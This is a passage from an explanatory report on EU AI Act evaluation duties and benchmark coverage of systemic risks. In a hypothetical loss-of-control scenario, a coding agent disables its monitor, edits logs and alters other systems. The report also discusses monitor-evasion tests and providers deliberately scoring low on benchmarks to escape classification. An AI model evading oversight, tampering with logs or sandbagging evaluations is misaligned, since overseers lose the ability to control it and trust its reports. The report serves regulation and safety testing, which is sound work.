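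For signatories, the criticism is only partly right. They must explain in the Model Report why they decided to release the model, and the AI Office can request their records of other key decisions. But the Model Report has no specific item for tests that a provider planned and then dropped. In the hypothetical cyber entry, the AI Office would learn that the model had ten attempts at each task, but it would have to ask why the provider stopped at ten.

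### What the public sees

Providers send the Model Report to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish one "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

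The Code does not explain when publication is "necessary". The better argument favours publication, because outside researchers often find problems that a company and its regulator have missed, and they can do this only if they know what the company tested. The Code's rule of interpretation supports this view, because it ties every measure to the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A provider could still argue that the public needs nothing more because the AI Office already has the full Model Report. Even if a provider does publish, a "high-level description" might contain no scores. It could say "the model performed below professional level on network intrusion tasks" and leave out the 62%, the 72% and the unequal number of attempts. Many companies publish more than this in system cards, the documents that accompany major releases.

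### Relief for small firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger companies that the EU calls small mid-caps, may include less detail in their Model Reports, but only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They still have to submit a report, and a lack of staff would not justify leaving out a worrying result. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, which may be difficult for a small company to organise or afford.

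### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, has also signed, but only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must therefore submit Model Reports, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Many of the smaller signatories may have no model with systemic risk, so they would have no Model Reports to submit unless they chose to apply the chapter anyway.

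Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still absent from the Commission's list of signatories, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company missing from the list has not necessarily refused, since the Commission adds names as it confirms signatures.

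A company that signs the Code can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. The European Commission has also promised that if a company has not implemented every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and help it to comply.

Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice have the same duties under Article 55 and must explain to the AI Office how their own measures satisfy the Act. They do not have to use the Model Report format, but it is an obvious starting point for the gap analysis that the Commission recommends. For example, a non-signatory might give the AI Office direct access to all its test records instead of providing random samples, and argue that this is at least as informative.

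Non-signatories may end up disclosing as much as signatories, because they can expect extra requests, which may also cover changes to their models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office's first formal requests show that it expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

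## How are evaluations chosen, and which risks do available benchmarks leave untested?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code lists approved benchmarks, so providers choose their own tests. Signatories of the Code must choose tests that fit the risks they have identified. The best-known public benchmarks are of limited use for this because they mostly measure knowledge and reliability and contain almost nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or evading human oversight. Specialised tests cover some of these risks, but many are private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good they are.

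The Code comes closest to requiring benchmarks in its rules on "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, but the provider chooses the benchmarks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law sets out a loose set of risks but does not specify which technical evaluations would provide meaningful evidence about them. A fixed list would make models easier to compare, but companies could train models to do well on it, and it would soon go out of date.

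### From a risk to a test

Under Commitment 2 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, a signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to critical infrastructure, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, taking into account past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.

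The Code lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors, such as the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The lists are not exhaustive, and signatories do not have to test every item separately.

Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios that describe how each risk might lead to harm. The signatory also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from research papers, incident databases and expert interviews, and uses it to design the evaluations.

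The signatory chooses its methods only after that. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and at least state of the art. They must cover the relevant modalities, so a scenario about telephone fraud would call for tests of speech as well as text. The signatory must include open-ended testing, but the Code lists other methods, including benchmarks, only as examples.

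Benchmarks are probably most useful during development. Signatories to the Code must run lighter evaluations, which need not meet its full standards for rigour, at trigger points they set themselves, such as a certain amount of training computation. An automated benchmark can show within hours that a model has improved enough to need closer study.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template to help signatories write the Safety and Security Framework, including a part on selecting or building suitable evaluations. But each provider still chooses its own scenarios, which largely determine what gets tested, and the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of them. A provider that does not consider that its model might sabotage a safety experiment will probably not test for this, unless open-ended testing happens to reveal the problem.

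### An example: loss of control

A hypothetical provider has built a coding agent and also uses it on its own software. It has to assess loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The provider decides that the main sources of this risk are the agent's ability to evade oversight, its access to tools and any tendency to resist changes to its goals.

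In one of the provider's scenarios, an agent has to finish a job overnight, but a monitoring program keeps interrupting it. The agent switches the program off and edits the log. By the time an engineer notices, the agent has changed several other systems. To make the scenario realistic, the provider looks for similar incidents and asks its engineers how often they read the logs.

It could then choose from the following methods:

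| Method | Hypothetical test | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | 200 questions about monitoring software | Whether the agent knows how such software works |
| Task-based evaluation | Testers tell the agent to switch off the monitor without causing an alert | Whether it can evade oversight |
| Simulation | The agent gets an ordinary job and a monitor that slows it down | Whether it tends to evade oversight without being told to |
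| Model organism | Researchers train a copy of the agent to evade monitoring, then run the other tests on it | Whether those tests would detect the problem |
| Open-ended testing | The agent gets a broad goal and several days, and testers read the records | Whether it does something the scenario left out |

The question set costs the least of these and most resembles a popular benchmark, but it provides the weakest evidence because an agent could answer all 200 questions correctly without ever interacting with a monitor.

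Suppose the agent switches off the monitor in 12 of 20 attempts when testers tell it to, and never does so in 300 ordinary jobs. This shows that the agent has the capability, but the evidence about its propensity is less conclusive. With no cases in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or up to about 20 incidents a week if the company ran 2,000 such jobs a week. The result would also mean little if the agent had recognised the simulation as a test.

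The provider uses these results to model how the harm could unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and costs. The provider then compares this estimate with its risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Who else influences the choice

Technical standards could eventually narrow the provider's choice of evaluations. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards at the Commission's request, but the first request for AI standards, in 2023, covered high-risk AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models still work mainly from the Code.

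The Code recognises that signatories may also be able to rely on international standards, to the extent that these cover its provisions. Existing standards offer little help in choosing a test. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, typically do not prescribe a unified set of metrics. A company could therefore follow a standard management process and still choose a poor test.

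The AI Office has more direct influence. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the safety chapter's drafting urged the Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops. The Office is also paying for its own tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender divided into six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: the Code's four specified risks, plus "sociotechnical" risks. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model the risks and set thresholds. According to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a copy of the tender notice, they also develop new evaluation tools private to the Commission.

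FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the CBRN lot. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it commits to providing threat models, benchmarks for risk scenarios and assessments of frontier models. Keeping tests private prevents companies from training their models on the answers, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

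The AI Office is also consulting experts about how evaluations should work. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it seeks advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside testers need. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed a further step, placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

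The scientific panel and national AI security institutes mainly influence which risks providers consider. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the panel and initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Signatories do not need approval from any of these bodies for their tests.

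The institutes also influence testing through the tools they build. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no formal role under the Act, develops Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Emmerson's team used Inspect to build the index of European risk evidence described below.

### What the popular benchmarks cover

In 2025, a group of outside researchers measured how well popular benchmarks match the Code. Emmerson and colleagues describe their study as the one most closely related to the index. The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that commercial developers often include in their public reports:

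- MMLU, a very large collection of exam questions
- BBQ, a test of social bias
- CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions
- TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand according to which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the entire collection. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

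The table below lists all the capabilities and propensities in the final Code, with the number of questions the researchers found for each. A question could count under several headings.

| Type | Item in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Capability | CBRN and other weapons | 17 |
| Capability | Serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights | Not a category in the study |
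| Capability | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Capability | Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Capability | Learning new tasks adaptively | 169 |
| Capability | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 |
| Capability | Reasoning about itself, including whether it is under evaluation | 11 |
| Capability | Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Capability | Replicating, improving or modifying itself or its environment | 0 |
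| Capability | Automating AI research and development | 0 |
| Capability | Processing several modalities | 9,502 |
| Capability | Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Capability | Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Propensity | Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Propensity | Misalignment with human values | Not a category in the study |
| Propensity | Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
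| Propensity | Hallucinating or producing misinformation | 104,640 |
| Propensity | Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Propensity | Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Propensity | Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Propensity | Harmful resistance to goal changes, or seeking power | 15 |
| Propensity | Colluding with other AI | 0 |
| Propensity | Poor coordination or conflict with other AI | 0 |

Because MMLU and BBQ are so large, the researchers also calculated the shares within each benchmark and averaged them. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination, 31.2% unreliable performance, 17.2% discriminatory bias and 0.02% offensive cyber.

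Even the largest capability count, 9,502 questions on "several modalities", is misleading, because most of these questions describe a picture or diagram in words and could be answered by a model that cannot process images. The other capability counts add up to only 2,194, about 1% of the collection.

The researchers also grouped the results by the Code's four specified risks. They put coverage of loss of control at 0.4%, cyber offence at 0.8%, CBRN at 1.7% and harmful manipulation at 88.2%. The manipulation figure overstates coverage because it consists almost entirely of questions about hallucination and bias, and a model can get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly concerned manipulation, persuasion or deception. The loss of control figure also overstates coverage, because 813 of its 844 questions were labelled as misalignment with human intent,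 and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

### How far to trust these figures

The study covers six benchmarks that companies commonly publish and deliberately leaves out specialised and confidential evaluations. Its figures therefore describe only the usual public evidence, and a zero in the table does not mean that no test exists.

The MMLU count also seems inflated. The benchmark's standard test has 14,042 questions, but the study includes 115,700, which matches the full published dataset. Most of that dataset is additional training material that companies do not use when they report a score. Averaging across benchmarks reduces the effect on the shares, but not on the raw counts.

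The labelling is a further weakness. Offensive cyber questions are so rare that a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the comparison with the experts gives little evidence of how reliably Gemini recognised them. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of academic questions with fixed answers. It labelled exactly 1,852 questions in the same benchmark as hallucination, which suggests that it applied both labels to the same questions.

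But most of these errors overstate the benchmarks' coverage, so the main finding holds. A provider could do well on all six benchmarks and still know almost nothing about three of the four specified risks, and little more about the fourth.

### Specialised safety benchmarks

Better tests exist for some of these risks. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, his 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Joaquin Vanschoren reviewed what was available for each:

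| Risk | State of testing in mid-2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, which covers offensive skills, phishing and the misuse of tools that run code |
| CBRN | Several efforts under way | Work by RAND on biological knowledge, and Anthropic's safety levels |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money |
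| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete half the time |

The examples also show that some of this evidence is indirect. METR's measure indicates how much an agent can do on its own, but an agent that can work for a day without help may still stop when someone tells it to. A model that can trick another model into sending money may be much less successful with a person.

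Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren proposes two tiers. All general-purpose models would first take a relatively cheap set of capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats. Models that reach a capability threshold, show warning signs, or are intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would then take targeted benchmarks for each risk. Other models would normally need no further testing. A group of experts would set the threshold, and the benchmarks would need regular updates, perhaps every six months.

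The plan would save smaller providers money, but if the quick first-tier tests miss a dangerous model, the expensive tests never take place. The high-risk route also doesn't fit well with the Act, which regulates medical uses mainly through its rules for AI systems.

Vanschoren's second proposal is to classify models as having systemic risk based on their harmful propensities as well as their capabilities. He argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, and that safety benchmarks would identify such models. Considering propensities makes sense when deciding what to test, but using them to classify models conflicts with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A weak model that answers every harmful request may still help an attacker less than a textbook would. Harmful propensities could more easily support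 a classification when the model's capabilities are already close to the frontier.

The study predates the final Code and cites the third draft, so some of its references are out of date. For example, it refers to 16 safety commitments, but the final chapter has 10. The rule on rigorous evaluations, cited as Measure II.4.5, is now in Appendix 3.1. These changes do not affect the substance of its proposals.

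### What happens when testers change the question

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson and colleagues released in September 2026, groups 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks under the four specified risks and uses them to test 18 models. A higher score means safer behaviour.

Each item appears in its original form, as a set of four variations, and in a form the researchers call agentic. The variations are a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, a new framing such as "list the steps", and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer. In the agentic form, the model receives a job description, background documents and a request adapted to that scenario. The original form doesn't count towards the final score because models may have seen those questions in training.

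These are the results for seven of the 18 models, rounded to whole numbers. The average covers the reworded and agentic forms, and the worst case uses only the model's lowest score on each item across those forms.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 85 | 91 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79 | 80 | 75 | 77 | 59 |
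| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 16 |

Rewording made little difference on average, and no model's score moved by more than 3.5 points. The agentic form had a much larger effect, making seven models safer and eleven less safe. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell by more than 20 points. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original questions but 24 points lower in the agentic form. A regulator who saw only the original scores would have considered the two models about equally safe.

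Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Some of this drop is inevitable. If a model answers safely 90% of the time in each of five forms, and its failures are independent, it will answer safely in all five only 59% of the time. But the worst case matters for misuse, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until it works.

Rewording the items sometimes changed what they tested. A reviewer who did not know how the items had been altered compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on harmful manipulation did. The agentic form was also less realistic than its name suggests. In the published example, the model writes a reply but does not use any tools. Its instructions tell it to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", which few real employers would write. Some models may have scored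 badly because they followed that instruction.

The index mainly measures whether a model behaves harmfully, which differs from how much damage it could do. To allow for this, users can combine the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets an index of √(80 × 40), or about 57. If its capability score rises to 80 and its behaviour stays the same, the index falls to 40. The formula shows how much capability counts, but the weight is a judgement that no benchmark can settle. The researchers acknowledge that the index does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores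 did not represent.

### Do private and agentic evaluations fill the gaps?

Some gaps in benchmark coverage now have public agentic tests, including all three capabilities that had no coverage in the study of six benchmarks. METR's RE-Bench gives agents AI research tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests skills that a model would need to copy itself. SHADE-Arena gives an agent a hidden side task and checks whether a monitor catches the agent doing it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests for lawlessness more directly than exam questions can. It gives agents harmless requests that could lead them to break EU law, for example on data protection or discrimination.

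Public benchmarks leave some CBRN risks untested partly on purpose, because a detailed answer key on making a nerve agent would itself be dangerous. The obvious solutions are private tests and the proxy evaluations that the Code allows. The AI Office's contract with FAR.AI should also give the Office its own tests, so that it does not have to rely entirely on those of providers.

But private testing helps only if the testers can do their work properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. They argue that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. The Code does give examples, such as a version of the model with few safeguards, but the provider decides how they apply to a particular test.

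The gap in testing for harmful manipulation is probably the hardest to close, even though manipulation looked like the best-covered risk in the study of six benchmarks. The Code covers models that change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, often over many conversations. A question set can't measure that, and a simulation that uses AI in place of people may give misleading results. Experiments with real people would provide better evidence, but researchers cannot ethically try to manipulate an election to find out whether a model could do it.

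## When can a benchmark score change a provider's legal duties?

At present, only the amount of computation used in training creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has systemic risk. No benchmark score automatically puts a model in that category, but a provider can use low scores to argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can use high scores as grounds for adding a model. Under the Code, a signatory may also be able to skip external evaluation and the public summary if its new model scores no higher than an older one.

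### The computing threshold

Article 51, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names no benchmarks and sets no score for high-impact capabilities. Its only number is a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes a model has these capabilities.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers should estimate this total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before the model exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the method. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its computation, because later training counts towards the total.

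It is less clear whether a provider must notify the Commission of a model that matches the most advanced models with less computation. Read literally, the text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, and the short summary above that text lists such capabilities as a separate trigger. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts new rules, a provider must notify only if its model crosses the computing threshold or if it heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Neither the summary nor the guidelines is binding. A cautious provider of an unusually efficient model would notify the Commission anyway, because the guidelines also state that the extra duties apply as soon as a model meets the legal condition.

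The Commission could settle the matter with a delegated act under Article 51(3), which lets it change the computing threshold and add benchmarks or indicators. The European Parliament or the Council can object to such an act. If the act set a benchmark threshold, a model that reached it could trigger the same two-week deadline. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act, designated any model as having systemic risk, or published the list of such models that Article 52(6) requires.

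### Arguing a model out of the category

A provider that crosses the computing threshold can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for evidence about the model's capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results". A provider that has not yet trained the model has to rely on forecasts. It might test several smaller models, plot their scores against their training computation and extend the curve. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use.

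The provider has to prove its case, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the model's training computation exceeds the threshold. If two models have the same mediocre forecast performance, the provider of one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than the provider of one trained with 9 × 10²⁵.

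A model's age also helps its provider argue that it should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Meta must bring Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, into line with the Act by August 2027. By Meta's figure, training the model took about 3.8 times the threshold amount of compute, but Meta could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the best models.

When the Commission decides whether a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risk, it does not count safeguards such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The provider can rely on them later, when it shows how it has reduced the risk. This is sensible because a safeguard can fail or an attacker can remove it.

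Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. A signatory of the Code must still finalise its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notification. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if a model forecast to score 50% on a science benchmark actually scores 80%.

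The guidelines do not specify the test conditions for these scores. A provider could run a benchmark with a short time limit and no tools, report a poor result and describe its model as ordinary. The Commission would need to ask about the settings before giving the result much weight.

### When the Commission designates a model

The Commission can also designate a model itself if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria it must take into account:

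- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities
- reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users.

The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations also covers how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. According to the European Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex does not set a minimum score or weight the criteria, so the Commission could designate a very widely used model even if its scores are average.

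The provider of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". New benchmark results showing that other models have moved far ahead would probably qualify. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties apply from the date the model met the legal condition, and it may also face a fine.

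### A proposed benchmark formula

Computation is easy to count but only loosely related to ability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests using a combined benchmark score instead. The Joint Research Centre published the study, but it is a proposal by three outside experts, not Commission policy. It also leaves open whether its method is suitable for legal classification.

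The experts recommend widely accepted, publicly available benchmarks that together cover a diverse range of general abilities. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. It must not be saturated, which happens when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

They suggest six benchmarks, but their worked example uses only four:

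- MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The other two, small versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine learning tasks. Leaving them out makes the example less useful for judging autonomy and tool use, which the Commission considers potentially decisive.

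The experts use principal component analysis to combine 33 models' scores on the four benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The method puts the scores on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the first principal component, captures 69% of the variation, and the experts interpret it as general capability. The next two components capture 18% and 6%.

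With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the resulting formula is:

capability score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' scores on it varied less, so each percentage point counts for more. On the common scale, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%, so the study also includes a simpler version based on a plain average.

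The result for OpenAI's GPT-4o is:

| Benchmark | Score | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 |

The study reports 0.993, and the small difference comes from rounding in the published multipliers. The scale's maximum is only 4.90, which a model would get with perfect scores on all four benchmarks.

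### Where to set the threshold

The formula ranks models but doesn't set how high a model must rank to count as one of the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator and use GPT-4o as an arbitrary example. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that level. Only two would if o1-preview were the reference, so the choice of reference model matters far more than the exact weights.

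To save money, the experts suggest testing models in stages. The percentages are illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Those below 40% on the first or 45% on the second drop out.
3. The rest take the remaining benchmarks, and the formula gives their overall score.

The study does not specify whether a model must fail both second-stage tests to drop out. If failing one is enough, 19 of the 33 models in the table would stop after the first stage and three more after the second. All nine models that match or exceed GPT-4o would reach the final stage, so stopping models early would not change the outcome in this sample.

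These are the study's results for some of the models:

| Model | Capability score | Result with GPT-4o as the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | Above the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Above the threshold |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Sets the threshold |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Reaches the final stage but falls just short |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | Drops out at the first stage |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | Drops out at the second stage |
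| Llama-2-7b | −1.75 | Drops out at the first stage |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | Drops out at the first stage |

The formula and the computing threshold give conflicting results for some of these models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took well over 10²⁵ operations, but the model scores below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4o, but its training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the legal threshold. That estimate applies the usual rule of thumb to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek trained it on. The best argument for using benchmarks is that a rule based only on computation becomes less reliable as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

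But whether a model meets a benchmark threshold can also depend on a tiny difference. Mistral Large falls short of GPT-4o's level by 0.05, which is equivalent to about three more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond. A provider's duties should not depend on a margin that ordinary statistical error could produce, so a regulator would need to set a range around the threshold within which it considers other evidence.

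### How reliable is the formula?

The experts used Kendall's tau to test whether small changes would alter the ranking. Kendall's tau equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
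| Removing one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Removing two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Removing 30 of the 33 models, averaged over 100 random draws | 0.81 |

With 33 models, a value of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs change order, so the ranking is fairly stable. But these tests do not measure how often a model would cross the threshold, and they cannot detect a fault in the original scores.

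DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, and DeepSeek reported a score of 84% on MMLU-Pro. In the study it scored only 49.9% and finished below Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The researchers acknowledge the problem and describe their table as a demonstration, but under the proposed stages this faulty result would have cleared DeepSeek-R1 after a single test.

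Other entries look wrong too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, although random guessing would give about 10%. Llama-2-7b is listed as solving 73.3% of the hardest mathematics problems, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4o. The researchers estimated a few missing scores statistically, and the Llama-2-7b score may be one of them. A regulator could catch many such errors by checking every score that is below chance or very inconsistent with a model's other results.

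### Is the basket already out of date?

None of the four benchmarks met the study's definition of saturation in its own data. Even on HumanEval, the easiest of the four, the three highest-ranked models scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, all more than one point below the maximum. According to the study, however, HumanEval may no longer have meaningfully distinguished the leading models by May 2025, and MMLU-Pro was possibly almost saturated.

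The definition is too strict to be a useful warning. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so it would count as saturated only if three models each failed no more than one. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and the benchmark may never count as saturated. The experts would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for such errors.

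A formal check for 2026 would need the current leading models' scores under the study's exact settings, which often differ from those companies use in their announcements. But the leading models are now far stronger than any in the table, and the basket is very probably too easy for them even if it passes the literal test. A model scoring 95% on every benchmark would get 4.39 and one scoring 97% would get 4.60, a difference of 0.2, which is a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. The formula could still identify models that are clearly behind, but it would be little help in deciding which ones belong at the frontier.

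The experts expected this and recommended updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. The Commission might not be able to amend a delegated act that often. It would be more practical for the act to set out the method and leave the list of benchmarks to a separate document that the Commission can update more quickly, if EU law allows that much delegation.

### Preventing deliberately low scores

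A provider that wanted to avoid classification could train its model to fail the chosen benchmarks, or simply test it badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score.
- The regulator prescribes the test settings. For the four benchmarks in the example, the model reasons step by step without seeing solved examples, and for all but MMLU-Pro the result is the average of three runs.
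- The regulator may use hidden questions to detect cheating, along with statistical analysis and reports from whistleblowers.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better score with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's score counts.

The experts also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since a low score makes a product look weak. This would work only if the regulator or the provider published the score. Otherwise, a company could advertise an excellent result obtained with extra tools and send the Commission a poor one obtained without them. The last safeguard is more convincing, but it requires the AI Office to run the tests itself. Tests of agents would be the hardest to police because the software around the model affects the result so much.

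Even an accurate score would measure only general ability, a gap that Vanschoren's separate proposal to add safety benchmarks tries to address.

### ESM3 and models that do not use language

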